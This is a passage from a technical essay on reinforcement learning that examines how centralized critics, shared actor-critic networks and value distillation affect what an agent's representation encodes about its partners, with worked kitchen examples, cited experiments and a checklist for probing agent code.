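The first two weights show why a centralized Q can make learning noisier. Both have the right average, but the critic given only the clue has already averaged over the partners, while the critic given every trait leaves that averaging to the actor's updates. Lyu and colleagues proved that a centralized critic never gives a gradient with lower variance than an equally accurate critic given only the actor's history.

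They illustrate the variance a centralized critic can add with a breakfast game. One agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other pairs earn 0. If the second agent picks at random, a critic that sees only the first agent's choice values cereal at 1.5, while a centralized critic values it at 3 or 0 depending on the drink. The variance here comes from the partner's action, but it can also come from what the partner has observed. In their 2024 analysis, Lyu and colleagues add the state of the world as a further source. A critic that sees only the actor's own history gives a gradient with no more variance than one that sees the joint history, which in turn gives no more than one that sees both the joint history and the state.

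The last two rows explain why many researchers nevertheless expect centralized critics to reduce noise. A baseline is a number that the procedure subtracts from the return before it updates the actor. It may depend on x as well as h without changing the average update, because its own contribution is zero:

Σₐ π(a | h) b(h, x) ∇ log π(a | h) = b(h, x) Σₐ ∇π(a | h) = b(h, x) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of the actions always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0. A baseline that sees the pace subtracts 8 from the return with a fast partner and 2 from the return with a slow one, which removes the variance of 9 that comes from the pace. Ebi and colleagues use the law of total variance to make the same point, that knowing an extra signal can lower the average variance of the return but can't raise it.

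Replacing a clue-only Q with a centralized Q adds variance, while subtracting a centralized baseline from an actual return removes it, so the two effects are compatible. An experimenter should therefore check which one the training code does. In both cases, training strongly favors a critic that represents the pace, but the actor has no access to the pace.

Baisero and Amato question whether the state helps by giving the critic extra information. The gradient requires only the history's value, so they think the state helps mainly by summarizing a history that is hard for the critic to process. They conjecture that any state drawn at random from those consistent with the history would work as well as the true one. In the kitchen, this works if Q weights the updates directly, because the traits of an imaginary partner drawn with the right probabilities give values with the same average and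 variance. It fails for a baseline, because subtracting 8 or 2 according to an imaginary partner's pace would no longer match the return and would raise the variance from 11.56 to 20.56.

### Critics that see the state without the history

The averaging argument holds only if the critic receives h as well as x. Many published critics receive only the state of the world, which can bias the actor against learning about its partner.

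Suppose that the kitchen agent gets the clue only if it chooses to watch its partner first, which lowers its reward by 0.5. Early in training it watches in half its episodes, follows the clue when it has one and guesses otherwise. It earns an average of 6.2 after watching, or 5.7 once the 0.5 is subtracted, and 5 after skipping, so watching is better. A critic whose only input is the partner's traits gives the same estimate whether or not the agent has watched. It values a fast partner at 8.6, halfway between 9.2 after watching and 8 after skipping, and a slow one at 2.6, halfway between 3.2 and 2, so its average estimate is 5.6 after either choice. If the actor learns from these estimates, watching appears to be worth 5.1 and skipping 5.6, so the actor stops watching. A probe would then find no information about the better job in the actor, although the task rewards having it. As in Jong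 and Stone's example, learning from complete returns would avoid the error.

Baisero and Amato prove that this can happen whenever two histories leave the same uncertainty about the state but lead the agent to act differently. The two histories have different values, but a state-only critic gives both the same average. Baisero and Amato also show that the value of a state is generally not well defined for an agent with memory, because computing it requires the probability of each past history given the present state. That probability depends on how much time has passed, which the state need not record. Lyu and colleagues fix the definition by weighting histories by how often they occur, discounted over time, and prove that the bias remains.

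Their example is Dec-Tiger, in which two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one. Listening gives a reward of −2 and tells each agent the tiger's side with 85% accuracy. The reward is 20 if both agents open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors. For agents that listen twice and then open the likelier door, a state-only critic values listening at −18.175 after every history. The correct value at the start of the episode is −16.175. Once both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 19.93. Listening once more before opening it is therefore worth about 18, but the state-only critic still values listening at −18.175.

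Baisero and Amato tested the consequences on eight navigation tasks that require memory, with 20 runs for each method. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the agent has to visit a priest to learn which path leads to heaven before choosing one. The state-only critic gave the fork in the path the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest. A critic with both history and state learned to give the fork a higher value after a visit, and the agent trained with it was the only one that learned either Heaven-Hell task. The agent with the state-only critic failed completely in four tasks, slowly reached a mediocre policy in two, collapsed after early progress in one and did well in one.

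State-only critics work when the agent's current observation tells it nearly everything it needs. Lyu and colleagues found that these critics gave the best results in most of the scenarios they tested from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of combat tasks in which distant units rarely affect the best action. Partner-modelling experiments are usually designed so that the current observation is not enough and the agent has to work out the partner's traits from past behaviour. If an agent trained with a state-only critic in such an experiment holds little partner information, the critic is a possible cause.

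### Knowledge that the actors cannot use

Even an unbiased critic may learn things about the partner that never help the actors. In the Climb Game, for example, two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 11 if both take the first and 5 if both take the third. If one takes the first, they lose 30 if the other takes the second and earn 0 if the other takes the third. A centralized critic quickly learns that the first pair is worth 11. But when the partner acts at random, an agent that takes the first action expects (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, so the third action has a higher expected payoff for both agents. In 50 runs per method, Lyu and colleagues found that actors settled on the third action with either centralized or individual critics, while a single controller for both agents always found the first. What the critic learned about the best joint choice did not reach either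 policy, because each actor's updates averaged over what its partner actually did.

A recycling task tests the same limit with a partner trait, battery level. Two agents collect small targets alone or large ones together, and each sees only its own battery level. To benefit from the large targets, an agent has to estimate its teammate's battery level from its own history. Lyu and colleagues trained agents with critics that received the state, the joint history or both. None of the agents learned to recycle large targets, so giving the critic direct access to the partner's trait was not enough to teach the actor to infer it.

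Most of Lyu and colleagues' comparisons showed little difference between centralized and individual critics, including tasks in which agents push boxes, chase prey or fight in StarCraft. Where the two differed, individual critics usually did better. In a cleaning maze, for example, agents trained with a centralized critic both took the longer path and neglected the shorter one. In a box-pushing task with a near target worth 10 and a far one worth 100, history-based critics, both centralized and individual, led agents to the near target. A state-only critic led them to the far one, so its bias happened to help. Lyu and colleagues still recommend critics that see both history and state. These have the highest variance in theory but are often easier to train accurately, and that ease can matter more in practice.

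### Teachers and beliefs

A designer can also use privileged information to train a policy instead of a critic. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this approach, called expert distillation, from the asymmetric actor-critic training discussed so far. In expert distillation, a teacher that sees the state learns to act well, and a student that sees only observations learns to imitate it.

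They prove that the student can end up with a worse policy than its own observations allow, even with unlimited data. In the kitchen example, a teacher that sees every trait always assigns the better job. A student that sees only clue A and imitates the teacher with the usual log-probability loss learns to assign A 80% of the time and B 20%, because the teacher assigns them at those rates when the clue is A. The student earns an average of 0.8 × 6.2 + 0.2 × 3.8 = 5.72, instead of the 6.2 it would earn by always following the clue. Cai and colleagues show that distillation works well when the history identifies the state exactly, which in the kitchen would require a clue that is never wrong.

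Distillation also changes what partner information is needed for learning. If some clues are right 80% of the time and others 95%, the optimal action after a clue depends only on which job the clue favours. But the student's imitation loss rewards it for representing how reliable the clue is, because its action probabilities have to match how often the teacher takes each action. This requirement applies to the network that acts, so separating the actor from the critic does not remove it.

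For asymmetric actor-critic training, Cai and colleagues find a different weakness. In the standard version, each update uses only the histories in the sampled episodes, so the amount of experience grows along with the amount of computation. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, that amount grows faster than any polynomial, even in a class of tasks for which more efficient methods exist. They propose averaging the critic's values explicitly over the actor's belief b(h), its probabilities for the hidden state, before each update:

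new π(a | h) ∝ old π(a | h) × exp( η × average over x from b(h) of Q(h, x, a) )

The step size η controls how far the policy moves. After clue A the averages are 6.2 and 3.8, so with η = 0.5 an actor that was choosing evenly would now choose A about 77% of the time. This method needs a separate belief model, which the designers train with access to the true state. If an experimenter finds accurate probabilities for a partner's traits in such a system, they may come from this model, which the designers included deliberately.

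### Measuring what the critic gains from a trait

Ebi and colleagues offer two tests for choosing a critic's inputs, and an experimenter can also use them to check whether a critic had any incentive to represent a partner trait. The simpler test is to train one critic with the trait as an input and another without it, then compare their squared errors in predicting returns on new episodes. In the kitchen, adding the pace to a critic that already receives the clue and the chosen job cuts its squared error from 11.56 to 2.56, while adding the name tag does not reduce the error.

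The other test doesn't need a trained critic and can use episodes from a random policy. The experimenter predicts the return and the trait from the agent's history and action, then checks whether the two sets of errors are related. If episodes with an unexpectedly fast partner have unexpectedly high returns, the trait carries information about value that the history lacks. The test can miss some relationships, and a random policy may rarely reach situations where the trait matters.

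To validate the tests, Ebi and colleagues built artificial tasks with five state features. In the one they report in detail, the agent saw the first two features, while the reward depended almost entirely on the last two. The squared-error test gave an average p-value of 0.003 over ten runs when the critic also received those last two, and 0.80 when the critic's extra input repeated what the agent saw. The agent's summed returns were 123,000 with the useful features, 119,000 with all five and 106,000 with no privileged input. The standard deviations were between 16,000 and 19,000, so the small advantage of the useful features over all five could be chance. Both tests measure what the critic gains, so a positive result may explain why a trait is in the critic, but it doesn't show whether the actor has it.

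### What the training components receive in common systems

Published multi-agent methods differ in what their centralized component receives and in which network chooses the actions. The table combines descriptions from Lyu and colleagues, Baisero and Amato, and Mija's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using Centralized Critics in Collaborative Environments* (2022).

| Method | Network that chooses actions | Component used only in training | What that component receives |
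|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | An actor for each agent | A critic for each agent | All agents' observations and actions |
| COMA | An actor for each agent | One critic for the whole team | The state or all agents' observations, and their actions |
| MAPPO | An actor for each agent | A critic that estimates state values | History and state |
| QMIX | A Q-network for each agent | A mixing network that combines the agents' Q values into a team value | The agents' Q values and the state |

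In COMA, the baseline is the average of the critic's values over the agent's own possible actions, with everything else held fixed. For an untrained kitchen agent that assigns job A, subtracting this baseline gives weights of 2 and −2, the same as in the last row of the variance table. The critic has full information about the partner, but the subtraction cancels the effect of the partner's pace before the update reaches the actor.

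QMIX has no separate actor. Each agent chooses the action with the highest value in its own Q-network, so a network trained to estimate values is still used after training. The designer can discard the mixing network, but an agent's Q-network may still encode a partner trait that affects its Q-values, even if that trait never changes which action is best.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which learned to use boxes and ramps as tools, are a larger example of training with centralized critics. Lyu and colleagues list them among the systems whose critics receive the state. In such a system, a hider's critic can receive the position of a seeker that the hider can't see, so finding that position encoded in the critic would not show that the hider had inferred it.

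A method's name is only a rough guide to its networks' inputs. COMA has both state-based and history-based versions, and Mija's "MAPPO" is his own modification of MADDPG. An experimenter should therefore print the exact inputs of each network in the code that trained the agent.

### What can still reach the actor

An actor with its own network can learn about its current partner only through its own history. This puts a ceiling on what a probe should find:

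I(Z;P) ≤ I(H;P)

Z is the actor's hidden state, P is the partner's traits, and H is the actor's history. After training, the weights are the same for every partner, so hidden states can differ only because of the histories or chance. A clue that is right 80% of the time carries about 0.28 bits about the better job and nothing about the pace. If a probe measures 0.6 bits about the job, or any information about the pace, from this actor, something is wrong with the measurement or the inputs.

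In a larger task, the experimenter can estimate the ceiling by training a strong model to predict the trait from the actor's recorded observations and actions. If the probe of the hidden state does better than this model, privileged information may have leaked into that state. The model may also be too weak, because it is harder to predict the trait from raw histories than from a trained summary of them. The next step is therefore to inspect the actor's inputs for a leak.

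A recurrent actor can infer the partner's pace from the history. If the partner fetches three onions while the agent fetches one, the actor may store that the partner is fast, whether or not a critic used this information. An experimenter who finds the partner's pace encoded in an actor trained with a centralized critic should therefore not assume the information came from the critic.

An actor's weights can also hold knowledge about its partners as a group. Suppose that 90% of the training partners are better at A. An actor that always assigns A earns 6.6 on average, while one that follows the clue earns 6.2. Even after clue B, the partner is still better at A with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 69%, so the optimal actor ignores the clue. It uses the fact that most partners are better at A, but its hidden state need not contain any information about its current partner. If the same actor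 meets partners who are equally likely to be better at either job, its average falls to 5.

Conventions work in the same way. In the Dec-Tiger experiments by Lyu and colleagues, agents with a centralized critic gave up listening and both opened an agreed door at the first step. Each agent's weights encoded which door the other would open. Lyu and colleagues mention a similar solution for agents that must meet on a grid without seeing each other, in which they walk to a fixed spot and wait. If half of all training runs settled on each door, the weights would carry 1 bit about the partner's choice. A probe couldn't find that bit within a single run, because the partner's choice never varies within a run.

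To detect such knowledge, the experimenter can pair an agent with partners from another training run, or with partners whose traits occur in different proportions, and compare the returns. Mija did something close to this in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. He trained pairs of agents with and without centralized critics, then paired them with a model that imitated recorded human players. The agents with centralized critics learned about twice as fast, but with the new partner they did slightly better on some kitchen layouts and slightly worse on others. In his experiment, access to the partner's observations and actions during training did not help agents adapt better to an unfamiliar partner. He used one algorithm and one model of human play, so the result may not hold for other methods.

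Weights and history can also combine. For example, an actor that sees the name tag might train with only four partners, whose tags happen to match their better jobs. A probe trained and tested on those four partners can predict the better job perfectly from the hidden state, but it will do no better than chance among all 16. The experimenter should estimate the ceiling on the same partners used for the probe, and repeat both measurements with partners the agent has never met.

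The surplus formula from the previous section counts only information that varies from one partner to the next, so it leaves out knowledge about the group. That knowledge is best reported separately, as the change in return when the partners change.

### Three measurement errors

The simplest error is to probe the critic and report the result as the agent's knowledge. Lyu and colleagues describe a guessing game where this error would be especially misleading. Two agents each receive a random binary observation and try to match the other's. They earn 10 if both succeed, lose 10 if both fail and get 0 otherwise. A centralized critic receives both observations, so a probe could read the partner's observation from it perfectly. The actor has no information about that observation, and its expected return is 0 whatever it does. This mistake is easy to make in recurrent systems, because the actor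 and the critic may each have a hidden state and the code may store both in one object. A report should say which network and layer the probe used.

Another error is to feed privileged inputs to the actor itself. Mija describes appending the other agents' observations and actions to an agent's own observations and passing the combined vector to the "policy neural network". This may be a slip, since he writes elsewhere that the centralized critics are used only in training and that execution stays decentralized. If the description is accurate, the actor received its partner's information directly, so finding that information with a probe would not be evidence that the actor had inferred it. The averaging argument would also fail, because ∇ log π would depend on x.

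A quick test is to replace the partner's private data with data from another episode while holding the actor's legitimate history and random seed fixed. The actor's hidden state and action probabilities should stay exactly the same. If either changes, the actor has access to something it should not have. Both need checking because an actor can store a privileged input without acting on it.

A critic should be counted as part of the policy, not just as a training tool, if the finished agent still uses it to choose actions. Programs that play chess and Go, for example, search through possible moves and use a value network to judge the resulting positions. A kitchen agent could similarly estimate the return for each job and choose the job with the higher estimate. Removing its value network would then change what the agent does.

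If that network was trained on the partner's true traits, it also needs a substitute for them at execution. The agent could average over its belief about the partner, which gives estimates of 6.2 and 3.8 after clue A. The pace still doesn't affect the choice, because it changes both estimates by the same amount. An experimenter who probed only a separate actor network would miss the agent's belief about the partner, although that belief determines which job the agent assigns. The experimenter should therefore trace every network that runs between an observation and an action in the finished agent before deciding which partner information is needed for acting.

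## Checking whether the policy and the value function share a network

When a critic shares layers with the actor, training the critic can change those layers directly, even if the critic receives no information the actor lacks. This could happen in the earlier kitchen example, where the agent sees all four of its partner's traits, if the actor and the critic shared a torso.

### Which gradients reach the torso

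Most of the experiments below use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that collects a batch of experience, trains on it for a few passes, called epochs, and then collects a new batch. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, write the quantity that PPO maximizes as:

L(θ) = L_clip(θ) − c₁ L_value(θ) + c₂ L_entropy(θ)

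L_clip trains the actor. For each action taken, it multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, so it grows as good actions become more likely. It also limits how far one batch can move the policy. With the usual limit of 0.2, L_clip stops growing once the probability of an action with a positive advantage has risen by 20%. L_entropy is the entropy bonus. L_value is the critic's squared error, and the value coefficient c₁ sets the weight of this error. Garcin and colleagues use 0.5, and Mon-Williams and colleagues use 1.0.

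With a shared torso, the three groups of weights follow different gradients:

- Action head: ∇L_clip + c₂ ∇L_entropy
- Value head: −c₁ ∇L_value
- Torso: ∇L_clip + c₂ ∇L_entropy − c₁ ∇L_value

The value loss reaches the torso but never the action head's own weights.

Suppose one unit in the kitchen agent's torso outputs z = u × p, where u is an adjustable weight and p is +1 for a fast partner and −1 for a slow one. The value head computes V = m + w × z, where m is the average value and w is another weight. If the agent places partners who are better at A as well as it places those who are better at B, fast partners are worth 6 more than slow ones, so the correct value is m + 3p. The squared error is then (3 − wu)², and its gradient with respect to u is −2w(3 − wu). At u = 0.5 and w = 1, the error is 6.25 and the gradient is −5. With c₁ = 0.5, the update raises u by 2.5 times the learning rate.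 The gradient reaches zero only when wu = 3, and by then the torso encodes the partner's pace.

The action head could read the same unit. Suppose it already scores the better job 2 higher than the other, and also adds k × z to the score for job A. If k is 0, the agent assigns the better job 88% of the time and earns 6.52 on average. If ku is 1, it assigns the better job 95% of the time with half the partners and 73% with the other half, and its average reward falls to 6.37. The policy term therefore drives k towards 0, while the value term keeps u away from 0. After training, the torso encodes the pace but the action head does not use it.

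Lowering c₁ slows this process but does not change the outcome, because nothing in the kitchen counteracts it. The two objectives can compete in a network with limited capacity. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shared representation may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy if the critic's loss dominates, while the critic may become inaccurate and destabilize training if the actor's objective dominates. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) write in *Phasic Policy Gradient* that interference remains a risk however well the designer chooses the coefficient. An experimenter can't remove the critic's influence by setting c₁ to 0, because the value head would then learn nothing and the actor would lose its advantage estimates.

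### Designs between shared and separate

A stop-gradient lets numbers pass forward through a network but blocks the gradient on the way back. If the designer places one between the torso and the value head, the head can still learn from whatever the torso provides, but its errors no longer change the torso. In the kitchen, no gradient from the value loss would then reach u. Any information about pace in the torso would come from the random starting weights or the policy term, and the critic could use only that information.

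Sharing is easier to miss in recurrent agents. In one common layout, a single recurrent core feeds an action head and a value head. The code may define the heads as separate multi-layer networks, but both losses train the core, which is the agent's memory. Suppose the partner fetches three onions in the first few steps and then works out of sight. Remembering the partner's pace lowers the value error at every later step, and training propagates those errors back to the steps when the partner was visible. The value loss thus trains the core to store the pace in its hidden state. Mon-Williams and colleagues probed the hidden state of a recurrent PPO agent, so what their probes show depends partly on whether the critic also used that state.

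In other agents, the actor and the critic share an encoder that processes each observation, but each has its own memory core. The value loss can then shape the features that enter the actor's core, such as one that detects how fast the partner moves, but it cannot train that core to retain them.

Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) is harder to classify. Cobbe and colleagues gave the policy and the value function separate networks, but they added a second value head to the policy network and trained in two alternating phases. During the policy phase, PPO updates the two networks independently. After 32 rounds of this comes the auxiliary phase, in which the policy network makes six passes over all the stored data to minimize:

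L_joint = ½ (V_aux − target)² + β × KL(old policy, new policy)

V_aux is the estimate from the extra head. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they differ more. Cobbe and colleagues set β, the weight on the KL term, to 1. The extra head is used only to train the policy network's representation, and it shares every layer with the action head except the final linear one.

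This is about the worst case for measuring surplus partner knowledge. In the kitchen, the squared error would train the policy network to encode the pace as value information, while the KL penalty would discourage any change in its actions. An experimenter who saw two networks in the code and checked no further would count the pace as unexplained surplus.

Cobbe and colleagues also built a single-network version of PPG, which performed almost as well as the version with two networks. A stop-gradient keeps the value gradient out of the shared layers during the policy phase, but the value gradient reaches every layer during the auxiliary phase. An experimenter who finds a stop-gradient in the code therefore has to know when it applies before concluding that the value gradient does not train the shared layers.

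Later algorithms also transfer value information to the policy network. In *DNA* (2022), the policy network learns to reproduce the predictions of a separate value network, with a penalty for changing the policy. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces DCPG, an algorithm based on PPG that uses delayed value targets both to train the critic and to transfer value information to the actor.

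### Agents that act on the highest Q value

Value-based agents, such as those trained with Q-learning or QMIX, have no separate actor. They take the action with the highest estimated Q (the argmax). Mayor and colleagues test PQN, a value-based algorithm that minimizes the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The kitchen episode ends after one decision, so its target is just the reward.

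A kitchen agent trained this way has to output Q values of 10 and 6 for a fast partner who is better at A, and 4 and 0 for a slow one. The agent doesn't use the partner's pace to choose which job to assign, though it can appear to because the pace now lies on the path from observation to action. If an experimenter changed the network's representation of the pace from fast to slow, both Q values would fall by 6 and the agent would assign the same job.

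The experimenter should therefore test the chosen action, not the Q values. By that standard, acting still requires only 1 bit, and the Q loss explains why the network also encodes the pace. A stop-gradient can't remove the pace, because the network learns both the pace and which job is better from the same loss. Dueling networks, a common variant, compute Q as a state value plus an advantage. Only the part that computes the state value would then need the pace, so the experimenter could probe the other part separately.

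Errors in learned Q estimates can accidentally make an agent's actions depend on its partner's pace. Suppose that, with some partners, job A is worth 0.1 more than job B whatever their pace, but the network overestimates job B by 0.2 when the partner is slow. The agent will then assign the slow partners to job B and the others to job A. Partner information can therefore change an agent's actions even when the agent doesn't need it to act.

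### What changed when Garcin and colleagues separated the networks

Garcin and colleagues measured how much information of different kinds the actor and critic hold when they share a torso and when they don't. They used all 16 games in Procgen, the benchmark that includes Ninja. Each agent trained on 200 levels of one game for 25 million steps, seeing 64 × 64 colour images and choosing among 15 actions.

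At the end of training, they let each agent play its training levels and sampled 4,096 time steps from the recording. For each step they saved the torso's output Z, the output at the next step Z′, the action A, the identity of the level L and the discounted sum of later rewards V. They then estimated four quantities of mutual information from the distances between each point and its three nearest neighbours. This method doesn't require training a probe, and they found that the results were broadly the same with other numbers of neighbours and other distance measures.

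The table shows how the measures changed when PPO's actor and critic each got a torso of their own, relative to the shared torso.

| Measure | What a high value makes possible | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z;L) | Identifying the training level | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z;V) | Predicting the rewards still to come | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z,Z′);A) | Working out which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
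| I(Z;Z′) | Telling consecutive steps from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

Most of these results match the prediction from the kitchen example. The value of a situation depends on everything that will happen later in the level, so the critic's torso encoded the level and how one moment leads to the next. The actor's torso dropped nearly all the information about how moments connect and kept more about actions. The same division appeared in PPG and DCPG. Separating the networks also improved performance, and the extra weights don't fully explain the gain, because a separated PPO agent outperformed a shared one that had four times as many parameters.

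The drop in level information matters because it lowers an upper bound on overfitting. Garcin and colleagues show that the gap between an agent's average return on its training levels and on all levels is at most √(2D² × I(Z;L) / n), where I(Z;L) is the information the actor's representation Z carries about the level L, n is the number of training levels and D is the width of the range of possible values. A 20% fall in I(Z;L) lowers this bound by about 11%.

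The separated actor still held much of the level information. Some of this is unavoidable. If defective parts are more common in one level of the assembly-line example, then "reject" is the right answer more often there, so a representation of only the right answer gives a clue to the level. In the kitchen, an actor that encodes only the better job narrows 16 possible partners to 8. The information needed for acting can reveal part of a partner's identity, so a probe that predicts identity above chance doesn't prove that the actor holds more partner information than it needs to act.

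Value distillation reversed the effect, so that an actor with its own network extracted a larger share of the level information than one that shared its network with a critic. Garcin and colleagues calculated what share of the level information in the observations reached the actor's torso. It was 65% for shared PPO, 52% for separated PPO and about 76% for PPG with separate networks. They attribute PPG's larger share mainly to its extra gradient updates, since it made four times as many distillation updates as shared PPO.

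### Why the actor's value information rose

In one entry of the table, the separate actor's torso unexpectedly held 37% more value information than the shared torso, even though the value loss no longer trained the actor. The only remaining link between the actor and the critic was the advantage, which training computes from the critic's estimates.

Garcin and colleagues considered two ways that link could have had this effect. The advantages might train the actor's torso to extract value information from images. Alternatively, the critic's estimates might change the policy so that the agent visits situations whose images contain more value information. The actor's torso would then pass on more of it without getting any better at extracting it.

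To tell these apart, they divided the information in the torso by the information in the observations:

C(Z;V) = I(Z;V) / I(O;V)

Here O is the observation, and they capped the ratio at 1 because their method sometimes underestimates the information in images. The shared PPO torso extracted 89.3% of the available value information and the separated actor extracted 90.1%. With standard errors of 2 and 4 points, the difference is not significant. But the observations contained more information after separation, so the actor's torso passed on about the same fraction of a larger amount.

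A small change to the kitchen shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent can stand in either of two equally good places but can see its partner's pace from only one of them. If it stands in that place in half its episodes, its observations contain 0.5 bits about the pace on average, and a torso that passes on 90% of this information holds 0.45 bits. If the critic's estimates lead the agent to stand there in three quarters of its episodes, the observations contain 0.75 bits and the torso holds about 0.68. The torso then holds 50% more information about the pace, even though the actor's loss provided no new training signal for encoding it.

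Further experiments support this account. Garcin and colleagues gave the critic an extra objective, MICo, which arranges its internal representation so that distances reflect differences in value. In most cases the observations then contained more value information, even though the objective applied only to the critic. Training the critic to predict the environment's dynamics instead made it easier to work out the agent's actions from consecutive observations. The amount of level information in the observations hardly changed, as expected, since an agent doesn't choose which level it plays.

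The case against direct teaching is weaker than the case for changed data. Errors of 2 and 4 points could hide a shift of several points in the fraction extracted. The fraction of *level* information that the actor extracted also rose from 52.3% to 60.4%, with errors of about 3 points on each, when the separated critic had the MICo objective. This is not conclusive, but changed data can't easily explain it, because the level information in the observations stayed about the same. The comparison also can't settle the question for PPG or DCPG, in which distillation explicitly teaches the actor about value.

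So an experimenter can't assume a reading is clean just because the actor has a separate network. If a probe finds more of a partner's pace in one agent than in another, the experimenter should also compare how much each agent's history reveals about that pace, which is the ceiling from the previous section. The experimenter can then run both networks on the same recorded histories. Any remaining difference comes from the networks and not from where the agents went, although each network may behave oddly on histories that its own policy would rarely produce.

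### From levels to partners

These experiments involved single agents, so extending their findings from levels to partners is an inference. No published experiment appears to compare the partner information in shared and separate actor-critic networks.

The formal setting gives the inference some support. Garcin and colleagues define a level as the part of the state that the environment draws at the start of an episode and then keeps fixed. A partner's traits fit this description in the kitchen and in the experiments by Mon-Williams and colleagues with unchanging partners. These traits also affect the value of a situation, so identifying the partner should help a critic estimate value, just as identifying the level does.

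The size of the effect could differ for partner information, however. A Procgen level is recognizable from the background and layout of almost any frame, while a partner's pace shows only in what the partner does over time. The actor therefore needs memory to hold information about pace, and a memory trained without the value loss may not retain it. Separation could then remove more partner information than the 20% drop in level information suggests. An agent can also choose how much it watches its partner, which it can't do with its level, so the critic's effect on data collection could add partner information in a way that the level measurements don't capture. The Procgen percentages are useful for identifying which effects to look for, but not for predicting their size in a kitchen.

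### Replacing the value gradient with an advantage gradient

Raileanu and Fergus tried to give the actor a useful second training signal without the value information. Their algorithm, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), has a separate value network and a policy network with two heads, one for actions and one that predicts advantages. The policy network maximizes:

J_DAAC = J_π + α_s S_π − α_a L_A

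J_π is PPO's clipped policy term, S_π is the entropy bonus, and L_A is the squared error of the advantage predictions. The weight α_a is 0.25. The value network computes the advantages that the policy network learns to predict, but its own loss does not update the policy network.

In the kitchen, this change would remove the reason to encode the pace. If the agent assigns the better job with probability q at either pace, the advantage is 4(1 − q) for the better job and −4q for the other. A torso that serves an action head and an advantage head therefore needs to encode only which job is better. With other rewards, the advantages can depend on the pace too, as the section on requirements showed, so the experimenter has to check the rewards before assuming that an advantage head gives the torso no reason to encode the pace.

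Invariant DAAC (IDAAC) adds an adversarial discriminator, a small network that receives the policy torso's outputs for two moments in the same episode and predicts which came first. The torso is trained to make that prediction 50–50, which discourages it from encoding how much of the level remains. In a recurrent agent, this loss might also suppress partner information that the actor needs, because the agent usually becomes more certain about its partner as the episode goes on, which makes its confidence a clue to the time. Raileanu and Fergus used networks without recurrent memory on Procgen, so their results don't test this.

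They compared the algorithms on all 16 games, with 10 runs each. The scores below are percentages of PPO's score.

| Algorithm | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 ± 5.7 | 152.2 ± 5.8 |
| DAAC | 131.0 ± 6.1 | 162.3 ± 6.2 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 ± 5.9 | 163.7 ± 6.1 |

PPG did best on the levels it had trained on, and DAAC and IDAAC did best on new ones. This is consistent with value information helping an agent on levels it has trained on and hurting it on new ones. The adversary added 1.4 points on new levels, which is well within the spread between runs.

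Two further variants did worse than DAAC on new levels. One kept the separate value network but had the policy network predict values instead of advantages. The other added an advantage head to ordinary PPO and left the value loss in the shared network. Both results suggest that the value gradient in the policy's torso causes the worse performance. However, Raileanu and Fergus measured scores and value predictions and did not probe the torso for level identity. Garcin and colleagues did measure level information, and their findings on advantage prediction are mixed. Adding advantage prediction to the actor reduced the share of level information extracted in PPG from 75.5% to 63.3%, but left it at about 53% in separated PPO. It made no noticeable difference to performance in most of their tests.

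### Why separation helps in some experiments and fails in others

Raileanu and Fergus added the advantage head because they expected plain separation to fail. They cite an experiment by Cobbe and colleagues in which PPO with separate networks learned far less on Procgen than PPO with a shared one, and made no visible progress on many of the games. They argue that this happened because the policy gradient is too sparse and noisy to train a network to interpret images, while the value loss provides a denser signal. But Garcin and colleagues found that separating PPO's networks improved scores on both training and new Procgen levels.

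The setups differ in several ways. Each batch size below is the number of parallel environments multiplied by the number of steps collected from each.

| Study | Benchmark | Steps per batch | Epochs with separate networks | Effect of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | Procgen | 65,536 | Not stated | Much worse |
| Garcin and colleagues | Procgen | 16,384 | Actor 1, critic 9 | Better |
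| Mayor and colleagues | Ten Atari games | 1,024 by default | 4 by default | Collapse, avoided with more environments |

The number of epochs is a likely reason for the disagreement. A shared network has to train its actor and critic for the same number of epochs, and both Cobbe and colleagues and Garcin and colleagues used 3. But when Cobbe and colleagues varied the two numbers independently in PPG, one epoch was nearly always enough for the policy, while the value function gained from many more. Garcin and colleagues therefore used 1 epoch for the policy and 9 for the value function when they separated the networks, and Raileanu and Fergus arrived at the same numbers by searching over settings for DAAC. If Cobbe and colleagues kept 3 epochs for both of their separate networks, the critic was probably undertrained. However, they found that extra policy epochs were of little use but not ruinous,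 so the number of epochs may not explain the whole failure.

The amount of data matters as well. Mayor and colleagues found that separate networks collapsed at the default settings on Atari games, but doubling the number of parallel environments, which gives each batch more varied experience, prevented the collapse. Small batches can't explain the failure Cobbe and colleagues saw, however, because their batches were the largest of the three.

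Part of the disagreement is about what counts as full separation. Garcin and colleagues cite PPG and DAAC as evidence that fully separating the networks helps, but both algorithms keep an extra head on the policy network to replace the lost value gradient. Cobbe and colleagues note that sharing is often unnecessary when observations are simpler than images. Separation may therefore do less harm in a kitchen that gives the agent a short list of positions and objects than in Procgen.

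An actor trained with a separate value network may encode nothing about its partner's pace because it never learned to cook. The experimenter could mistake this for evidence that the value loss had put that information in the shared network. Anyone who trains separate networks as a control should tune the epochs and the batch size for them and report the returns next to the probe results.

### A checklist for reading an agent's code

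1. Find the exact layer that the probe reads. List every head that receives its output, directly or through other layers, including heads that the finished agent no longer has.
2. Find every loss that contains a value estimate and note its coefficient. In an algorithm with several phases, do this for each phase.
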